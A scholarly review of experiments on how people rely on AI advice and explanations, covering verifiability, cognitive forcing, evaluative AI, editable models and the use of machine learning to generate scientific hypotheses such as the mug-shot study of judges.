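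Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept a model's wrong answers partly because checking takes effort. A person can accept the model's answer without effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes about as much effort as solving the problem, people have little reason to use the explanation to check. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

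Researchers asked 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated model suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the model was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could discover the mistake without solving the maze.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
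|---|---|
| Highlighted path, small maze (10 × 10) | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path, medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path, large maze (50 × 50) | Lower |
| Path written as "left, up, right…" | No clear difference from no explanation |
| Large maze, path turns blue after crossing a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Large maze, bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct answer | Lower |

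The highlighted path helped on large mazes, which take much more effort to solve than to check, and it also raised overall accuracy on them. The written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them onto the maze step by step, so they were hardly worth using. The effect of the bonus shows that people also respond to how much a correct answer is worth, so overreliance is not simply a fixed human bias.

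The 0% result comes from only 15 people, and the blue path made the error easy to see. The researchers paired every wrong answer with a visibly impossible path. A lender's model can't do this, because nothing in its data shows which of its predictions are wrong. SHAP would produce an equally tidy list of numbers whether or not the borrower was going to repay.

### Fok and Weld's verification argument

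Fok and Weld (2023) turned the effort of checking into a general account in *In Search of Verifiability*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To do better than the model alone, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.
2. That requires some way of telling, case by case, whether an answer is right.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which is different from showing that the answer is right.
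4. So explanations rarely produce complementary performance, except when they let people verify the answer with little effort.

They compare the exceptions to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

When people can verify answers perfectly, even a very bad model is useful. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible answers, a person alone is right 80% of the time, and the model is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the model's answer when it checks out and otherwise solves the problem alone. Their accuracy is then

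0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

What an explanation lets a person check matters more than its type. If a model outputs that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, a person can confirm the answer by reading the highlight. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the highlight isn't enough to confirm the label, because the rest of the review may be damning.

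Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | No complementary performance | Complementary performance, with or without the explanation | Complementary performance with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation didn't allow verification | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Explanation allowed verification | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pattern is weaker evidence than its perfect fit suggests, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. It also rests on only five successes, one of which is the maze study, whose designers built the explanations to be easy to check.

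The account fits most of the experiments in this section. The apartment formula didn't show what an apartment had sold for. A heat map might show that a model had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but the patient could still have pneumonia, so the clinician had to make the diagnosis from scratch. The possibility that a model is correct despite a faulty explanation, which Fok and Weld call being right for the wrong reason, helps explain why finding even an obvious fault may save a person no work.

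The meal experiment fits Fok and Weld's account less well. They count its explanations as unverifiable, but people could compare the photographs or notice that the model had mistaken apples for avocados. Even with the list of ingredients, people got only 48% right when the model was wrong, so they evidently don't always use the clues an explanation contains. In the book review experiment, highlighted words seemed to help people catch errors without verifying anything. On medium mazes, showing a path that people could easily check made no clear difference. An explanation that people can check is therefore not always enough, and people sometimes catch errors without one.

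A more serious limit is that many of the predictions people most want explained can't be verified when they are made. Whether a borrower repays, for example, depends partly on events after the application, such as a job loss. An explanation can only reveal a bad reason for the prediction, such as a data error. It can't show in advance that the prediction is correct.

Such cases also show a weakness in the usual measure of overreliance. Suppose two borrowers have identical records and the model predicts that both will repay, but only the first does. If a loan officer accepts both predictions, the usual measure counts the first decision as right and the second as overreliance, although the officer had no way to tell the borrowers apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer relied on the model when it was more likely to be right than the officer was. This is fairer to the officer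 but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how likely the model and the officer each are to be right on each kind of case.

Fok and Weld also conclude that whether an explanation is faithful to the model hardly matters for a single decision. If the explanation leads a person to proof of the right answer, it doesn't matter whether the model used that proof. This holds only for the person making the decision, since a developer looking for errors like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model needs to know what the model computes.

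### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

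The average covers very different situations. Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to do better on tasks where people created something, such as a text. They also tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the model.

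The model in Bansal and colleagues' experiment answered 65% of the logic questions correctly, about the same as the participants. Current language models are far better at such questions, so an online worker could rarely correct them. The experiments before 2023 are evidence about how people respond to explanations, but their accuracy figures come from older systems.

### Explanations written by language models

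A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, so its explanations resemble the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic task more than they resemble a SHAP chart. In that task, the arguments made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Both findings fit the verification argument, because people can check an answer against an outside source and can notice a contradiction without knowing the correct answer.

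In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

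Conversation may help in some tasks. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table came from experiments in which people could question a model about multiple-choice problems. Another experiment in the table, on questions about long documents, gave people fixed written arguments and found no complementary performance. In a conversation, a person can ask for the particular fact that would settle the matter, though the model's answer may be false.

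The older pattern therefore holds at least for the language models that researchers had tested by 2025. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, since Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions to mathematics problems harder for people to check.

### What short online tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour. Participants in the meal experiments took about seven to ten minutes, and those who judged reviews took about 13. People who use a model for months may learn where it fails, as the lung cancer radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' field study seem to have done. Long-term users may also stop checking a model's answers after a long run of correct ones. The simulated models were wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases, so participants encountered errors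 much more often than they would with a model that is wrong in one case in a hundred.

Researchers also need cases with clear answers, so Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews. But a child welfare worker or a doctor often has to decide when experts disagree. And an online participant who accepts a wrong answer loses at most a small bonus. The maze experiment suggests that people would check more if the stakes were higher, but their behavior for a 50-cent bonus is weak evidence of how a tired doctor would behave.

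A single session also can't show what happens to people's skills over time. Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond End Predictions* that ready-made predictions draw attention away from the case and towards the model, so people learn less about the task and may eventually lose skills they had. They cite an experiment in which people learned from explanations only when the model didn't also give them the answer. A hospital using such a model could get slightly more accurate diagnoses this year but have doctors who are worse at catching the model's errors in five years.

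## Trials of decision aids that do more than hand over a prediction

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section gave people a model's answer and varied what came with it. In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca and colleagues argue that developers build decision aids around a final prediction mainly because it is convenient. Organisations already have records that pair past cases with outcomes, so developers can use machine learning to turn those records into a predictor and make that the product, without having to learn what the people making the decisions find difficult.

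The child welfare tool in Allegheny County seems to fit this description, because it predicts removals from home, which the county had on record, rather than what the workers had to judge. Buçinca and colleagues propose studying the decision first, then building whatever supports it, such as a summary of the evidence or a prediction of some intermediate step. This approach may require new data, because existing records may not label the intermediate steps.

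A final prediction is sometimes the most useful thing a model can offer. If the model alone is more accurate than the person, any design that makes the person use its answer less could lead to worse decisions. Trials of such designs give some idea of how much worse those decisions are.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea in an AI decision aid with 199 people online. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate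 reduction and a flavour score. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Two versions of the aid showed this advice at once. Three others put something in the way:

- *On demand*: people had to click a button to see the advice.
- *Update*: people had to answer first, and could then revise their answer.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

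The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles more than tripled people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, although people with no AI did much better still. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The two rows imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% if they met an obstacle. The AI got three times as many questions right as wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

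People tended to do worst on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the aid most. But adding an obstacle only slightly lowered their wish to use the aid, from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the versions with obstacles significantly more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at finding the right ingredient to replace, so the evidence that obstacles widen the gap between them is mixed.

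### Explanations without an answer

A decision aid can also give people the explanation and leave the conclusion to them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, took this idea partly from research on navigation. In one study they cite, people who could see their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but they learned more without the arrows.

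Gajos and Mamykina ran a quiz about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three different questions. People answered one without help, one with help and one afterwards, again without help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

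(score afterwards − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 70% therefore scores 0.4. If the score fell, the change is divided by the earlier score instead. The immediate benefit is calculated in the same way, from the questions people answered with help. The last column shows the learning score for facts on which the same people never got help and were only told whether their answers were right.

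| Help from the simulated AI | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only people who got the explanation by itself learned significantly more than they did without help, and a repeat with new participants confirmed this. Answering first didn't help people learn, although it had reduced overreliance in the earlier trial. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may reflect more on what they already know, or may simply accept or reject the AI's answer, without combining its explanation with their own knowledge.

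Leaving out the recommendation doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy, though each row comes from a separate experiment with different people. The explanations made it easy to answer without one, since anyone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat only has to find the avocado. A SHAP chart wouldn't lead a loan officer to the right answer so directly.

The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments couldn't show what people would have learned from a wrong explanation. Half the participants in the first experiment finished within six minutes. The results support the worry that ready-made answers stop people from learning, but they don't show that professionals lose skills they already have.

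### Evidence for and against each option

An explanation without a recommendation still covers only the answer the model prefers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes giving people evidence about every option they want to consider. Miller imagines two wise friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them in a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

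Miller argues that a recommendation gives people a second problem to solve. A doctor who is trying to work out what is causing a patient's symptoms also has to work out why the system made its recommendation. Research suggests that expert decision makers use intuition to think of a few likely explanations, then look for evidence about each one. Miller calls an aid that supports this process evaluative AI.

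In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The screen highlights the three most likely without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents working software of this kind for images of skin cancer.

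Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with house prices. They calculated the evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence, where h is an option and x is a fact about the case:

weight = log(probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false)

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15% of the rest. Very good construction then multiplies the odds of a high price by four, and its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds rise from 1:2 to 2:1 and the probability from 33% to 67%. A negative weight is evidence against a high price.

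The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but was not told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
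| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Total time, minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0.)

Showing people the evidence for every price gave the best Brier score and took no longer. But the evidence came from the same model as the prediction, so it could contain the same mistakes. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the true price was high. In a follow-up where people wrote down their reasons, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices got this house wrong. People can also work out the model's prediction by finding the price with the most evidence in its favour, so this design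 only partly hides the prediction.

### The cost of withholding the answer

Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Their figures can be used to estimate what would happen with a better model. When the model was right, people who saw evidence for every price were about 6.6 points less likely to choose its answer. When it was wrong, they were 20.6 points less likely to choose it. Even if every wrong answer avoided in this way became a right one, the two designs would produce equally many right answers when the model was right about 76% of the time:

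0.76 × 6.6 ≈ 0.24 × 20.6

With a more accurate model, people would make more correct decisions if they saw the prediction. The same calculation for the cognitive forcing trial gives a threshold of about 79%. These estimates are rough because people might treat a better model differently. They also count all errors equally, while a hospital might accept a few more ordinary mistakes to avoid some dangerous ones. Still, many current models are right more than 79% of the time, so the objection to withholding their answers is serious.

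Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people were no more accurate when an AI's recommendation was left out. In each puzzle, the 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, people saw no AI, a recommendation with or without extra material, or tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

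Benk and Miller still argue for leaving it out, because recommendations changed the kind of mistakes people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Here a hit is finding a theme that is present, a false alarm is reporting one that is not, and Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. One person might have 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Both have a sensitivity of 2, but the first has a threshold of 0 and the second a threshold of −0.5. This means the second person reports a theme on weaker evidence.

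Recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", and in a criminal investigation it could lead to more false accusations. But it isn't necessarily harmful in other tasks. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.2, which means they were strongly inclined to say no. If missing a theme were as bad as a false alarm, a lower threshold might have been an improvement.

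The best evidence from professionals comes from Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They showed 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and gave the clinicians limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery, both or neither. In some cases the clinicians had no AI. In others, a display summarised patient information as it arrived and marked abnormal vital signs. In the rest, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

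| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the version with recommendations was significantly better than no AI. The last row directly estimates how much withholding the recommendation lowers accuracy. An odds ratio of 1.44 would raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, but the interval also includes no difference.

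Two details make it less likely that the recommendations themselves caused the whole improvement. Clinicians were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. Also, in the cases with recommendations, the answers they chose before the recommendation appeared and didn't change later were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% with the summary alone. The two displays were the same up to that point. The 64% excludes wrong answers that some clinicians later changed, which would explain part of the gap. Chance may explain some of the rest.

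Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A trauma team makes high-stakes decisions and is accountable for them, but it lacks the time to explore. Miller accepts that a plain recommendation may be better for decisions made in large numbers, and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

### Predicting the steps before a decision

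A model can also predict something other than the final answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, drew this idea from interviews with six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model. All six thought the model was useless. Its alerts often came after they had started treatment, and one emergency doctor said that relying on it would put them three to four hours behind. They also couldn't tell from a high score what to do next.

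Clinicians said they diagnose sepsis in four steps: they think of possible causes, order tests, use the results to narrow down the causes, and decide what to do. Epic's model helped only with the last step, which they felt they could already do. They wanted help with the earlier steps, such as knowing which tests to order.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, to provide this. It plots the patient's risk so far and for the next four hours, with a shaded band showing how uncertain the prediction is. A list next to the plot shows up to five missing laboratory tests. If a doctor clicks on lactate, for example, the plot shows how much narrower the band would probably become with that result.

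The software estimates uncertainty by filling in the missing test results with many plausible values and measuring how much the predictions vary. To judge a test, it fixes that test's result at one plausible value, measures the remaining variation, and averages this over many such values. It puts the test expected to reduce the variation most at the top of the list.

On past hospital records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software selected. This is good evidence that the software can find the tests that matter most to the model. But a test can make a prediction more certain without changing the treatment, and the records can't show whether doctors using the software would treat patients better or sooner.

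The six clinicians tried SepsisLab on ten patients' records and liked it. Several said it felt less like a competitor than Epic's model did, though one warned about showing too much information at once. However, complaints from these same six people had shaped the design, and the researchers didn't measure the clinicians' decisions.

Tools like this also depend on people choosing to explore. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested another interactive system and found that senior clinicians checked the patient's data much more thoroughly than junior ones, who might need the help more. The comparison included only three junior clinicians.

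### The model as critic

Sarkar has proposed that AI should challenge people's thinking instead of doing the work for them. A study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites gives some reason to expect this to help. Trainees who stuck to one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. An AI critic could supply that evidence to people who wouldn't look for it themselves.

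A recommendation shown after a person has made a decision can work as a simple form of criticism if it differs from that decision. Clinicians in the trauma experiment often saw such recommendations. When the clinician was wrong and the recommendation was correct, the clinician switched to the correct answer in 15 cases and kept the wrong one in 51. When the clinician was correct and the recommendation was wrong, the clinician gave up the correct answer in two cases and kept it in 29. After these disagreements, clinicians corrected more answers than they spoiled, but they kept most of their wrong answers.

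The display gave the same recommendation whatever the clinician had chosen, so it couldn't point out flaws in that clinician's reasoning. A display that could might change more minds. Time pressure may also have mattered, since Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to change their first answer when they had less time.

Clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted to be challenged. One emergency doctor found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting". Of the 35 participants, 12 ignored the recommendations. Some worried that overruling the AI could lead to legal trouble or make colleagues trust them less, and doctors with these fears may follow the AI even when they disagree with it.

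### Models that users can correct

The designs described so far let users reject a model's output but not change the model. Kulesza and colleagues developed explanatory debugging, in which users read an explanation of the model and edit the explanation to correct the model. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts email into folders. According to Le and colleagues, it shows users the important words and the folder sizes that contribute to each classification. A user who sees that a word is misleading can therefore fix the cause of an error instead of moving messages one by one.

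Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, extended this idea to whole decision trees. Their system, CoExplain, shows a model as a flowchart of questions, such as whether a patient's cholesterol is above a certain level. Users can change the questions, their order or the cut-offs, and then ask for help improving the result. The system works in three steps:

1. It converts the user's flowchart into an equivalent neural network.
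2. It trains the network to make better predictions, with penalties for moving too far from the user's flowchart. Users set the penalties with sliders, one for how similar the predictions should stay and one for the structure.
3. It turns the trained network back into a flowchart, and the user can accept all of it, some of it or none.

Forty-three students used a flowchart they could only read, one they could edit by hand, or CoExplain. They worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The first row below covers heart disease only, and the other rows are averages over all three tasks.

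| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users correctly predicted the model's output (flowchart visible) | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Model's accuracy on the kind of data it first learned from | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| Model's accuracy on the kind of data behind the users' guidelines | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Editing time, minutes | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Users who could edit the model were much better at predicting what it would do. But they had written many of the rules themselves, so this doesn't show that they would have understood someone else's model any better.

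Accuracy rose in one row and fell in the other because Chen and colleagues split each data set into two groups of cases that followed different patterns. The original model learned from one group, and the users received guidelines from the other. Editing made the model more accurate on the users' group and less accurate on the group it had learned from. The overall differences in the third row were not statistically significant. In practice, such edits help when the user is a better guide to future cases than the training data.

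A doctor would be right to delete the asthma rule from the pneumonia model, but users may also delete a correct rule just because it looks strange. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline rules were more accurate. AI help can also lead users to defer too much to the AI. One CoExplain user noticed that the system kept removing age from the house-price rules and decided it might be best just to follow the AI.

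People can also use an explanation to correct a single output without changing the model. Norkute's *The Role of Explanations of AI Systems* describes a test with people who review machine-written summaries of legal documents. Highlights showed which passages of the original document the model had given the most attention while writing. Reviewers worked significantly faster with these highlights, used them to add missing details, and sometimes found that a summary was wrong. Highlights that only marked wording shared by the summary and the document didn't make them significantly faster.

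## Studies that use models to discover and teach

The decision aids in the previous section helped people with one case at a time, but scientists often want to learn something more general from a model. If a model predicts new cases better than any existing theory, the data contain a pattern that those theories miss, and researchers can try to identify it. They can then test the pattern in a separate study, so nobody has to rely on the model itself.

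### Three roles for computers in science

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would be glad to have it but would still want to understand its predictions. They use a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that water expands when it freezes can tell that a full glass bottle may break in the freezer.

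Krenn and colleagues collected accounts from dozens of scientists and sorted the ways a computer could contribute to understanding into three roles:

- *An instrument* provides information that experiments can't reach. Simulations of the virus that causes COVID-19 revealed new functions of the sugars on its spike protein, and changed how researchers think about such sugars in general.
- *A source of inspiration* produces a surprise that people then explain. In a computer study of ammonia under high pressure, researchers found a stable structure with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, rather than the dense NH₃ they might have expected. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation.
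- *An agent of understanding* would do the explaining and generalising itself. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of this, either in the literature or in the scientists' accounts.

Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a computer understands something. The first is that it can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. To check the second, a referee would separately question a teacher, who may be a person or a computer, and the teacher's human student. The teacher passes if the referee can't find a difference in quality between their explanations. Krenn and colleagues leave aside whether the explanation is true, so a computer could pass by teaching a false theory well.

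Discovery alone doesn't meet either condition. A computer might find the best battery material, but chemists would gain no understanding unless they could use the underlying principle elsewhere. Rediscovering a known law is also weak evidence. Researchers have recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of solar system observations, but they knew what they were looking for and may have built hints into how they represented the data.

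Most of the successes that Krenn and colleagues describe come from simulations and searches rather than models fitted to data. An exception is in mathematics, where researchers used a model to find a possible relation between properties of knots that nobody had connected, and mathematicians then proved new theorems about it.

### How much a theory leaves unexplained

An opaque model can guide research without being interpreted, because comparing its accuracy with a theory's shows how much the theory has left to explain. The theory's accuracy alone doesn't show this. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that a large error may mean that a theory is poor or just that the outcome is noisy, since share prices are harder to predict from known features than the movements of planets.

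Fudenberg and colleagues separate the two with a measure called completeness. In the form given in *Theory as data compression* (2026), it is

(baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive rule. If the task is to predict how much people would pay for a lottery ticket, for example, the rule might be that they pay its average winnings. Since the lowest possible error is usually unknown, researchers often use the error of a flexible machine learning model in its place. Here are two invented problems in which a theory does equally well:

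| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the naive rule | 100 | 100 |
| Error of the theory | 60 | 60 |
| Error of the opaque model | 50 | 10 |
| Completeness of the theory | 40/50 = 80% | 40/90 = 44% |

In problem A, the theory already captures most of what its inputs can predict, so researchers who want better predictions should look for new inputs. In problem B, the theory misses a good deal of what its inputs can predict.

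Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete*, applied this idea to how people perceive randomness. They found that existing behavioural theories explained only about 15% of the variation that a machine learning benchmark could predict.

A theory's measured completeness depends on how well the benchmark model predicts. If a better model reduced the error in problem A to 40, the theory's completeness would be 67% rather than 80%. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that a machine learning model that fails to beat a theory might beat it with more data.

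A theory can also get a high score because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well the theory fits artificial data. We learn little about people from a theory that fits made-up behaviour as easily as real behaviour. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar penalty for flexibility into completeness. The usual score counts only a theory's best-fitting version, while the new one also counts the poor predictions the theory allows.

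Completeness is one number for a whole data set, so it doesn't show where a theory goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues developed a method for that, which they applied to moral decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). Researchers compare a readable theory with an opaque model case by case, and look for cases that the opaque model predicts well and the theory doesn't. Suppose 20 people each decide whether to take a sure sum or a lottery:

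| | People who chose the lottery | Theory's prediction | Opaque model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 80% | 60% | 61% |
| Second lottery | 80% | 60% | 79% |

The theory's predictions are off by 20 points for both lotteries. The opaque model is off by about as much for the first lottery, so that result may be due to chance, which is quite possible with 20 people. It predicted the second result correctly, so something about that lottery makes people's choices predictable, and a psychologist should try to work out what. Without the opaque model, the psychologist might waste time trying to explain the first result.

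Both models may also miss a case because neither has the right inputs, and the comparison can't reveal that. The work involved limits how widely researchers can use the method. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) presents an automated version.

### What influences judges

In the lottery example, the psychologist still has to think of an explanation. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, designed a procedure for this step too. They tried it on data from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data covered 51,751 arrests, and judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

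Ludwig and Mullainathan first trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision using only the defendant's mug shot (the photograph taken after an arrest). Its AUC was only 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. By comparison, the jailing rates of people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by 4.8 points. The network predicts what judges do, and they stress that it doesn't show that faces reveal who will commit crimes.

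The network might only have picked up known influences, such as race or age. To check, the researchers had people rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits from earlier psychology research: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other people looked at pairs of defendants of the same race, gender and approximate age, and guessed which one the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time. Together, these factors explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Taking them into account hardly weakened the relationship between the predictions and the judges' decisions.

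So the network relied on something else in the face. A heat map wouldn't help much in finding it, because it shows which pixels matter but not how they would have to change. When the researchers made a heat map for a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Changing the pixels directly to raise the prediction doesn't work either, because the image soon stops looking like a face.

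They solved this with a second model, trained to generate realistic mug shots. Starting from one artificial face, they moved step by step to similar faces with a higher or lower predicted chance of jail. The faces in one pair had predicted chances of 13% and 41% but were otherwise as alike as possible. Pairs of real photographs would have differed in many ways unrelated to the judge's decision.

Before using these pairs, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested the method on age, where they knew the answer. They asked participants which face had more of a hidden feature, without telling them what it was. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

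For the judges' decisions, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked what the difference was, nearly 40% described how well groomed the person looked. It matters that these people weren't the researchers, because someone with a theory about judges might project it onto ambiguous pictures.

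A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming. Judges had jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with a network trained on pairs of defendants matched for grooming, and people named a wide or heavy face. Defendants with the heaviest faces went to jail 7 percentage points less often than those with the thinnest. Both patterns were new to people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

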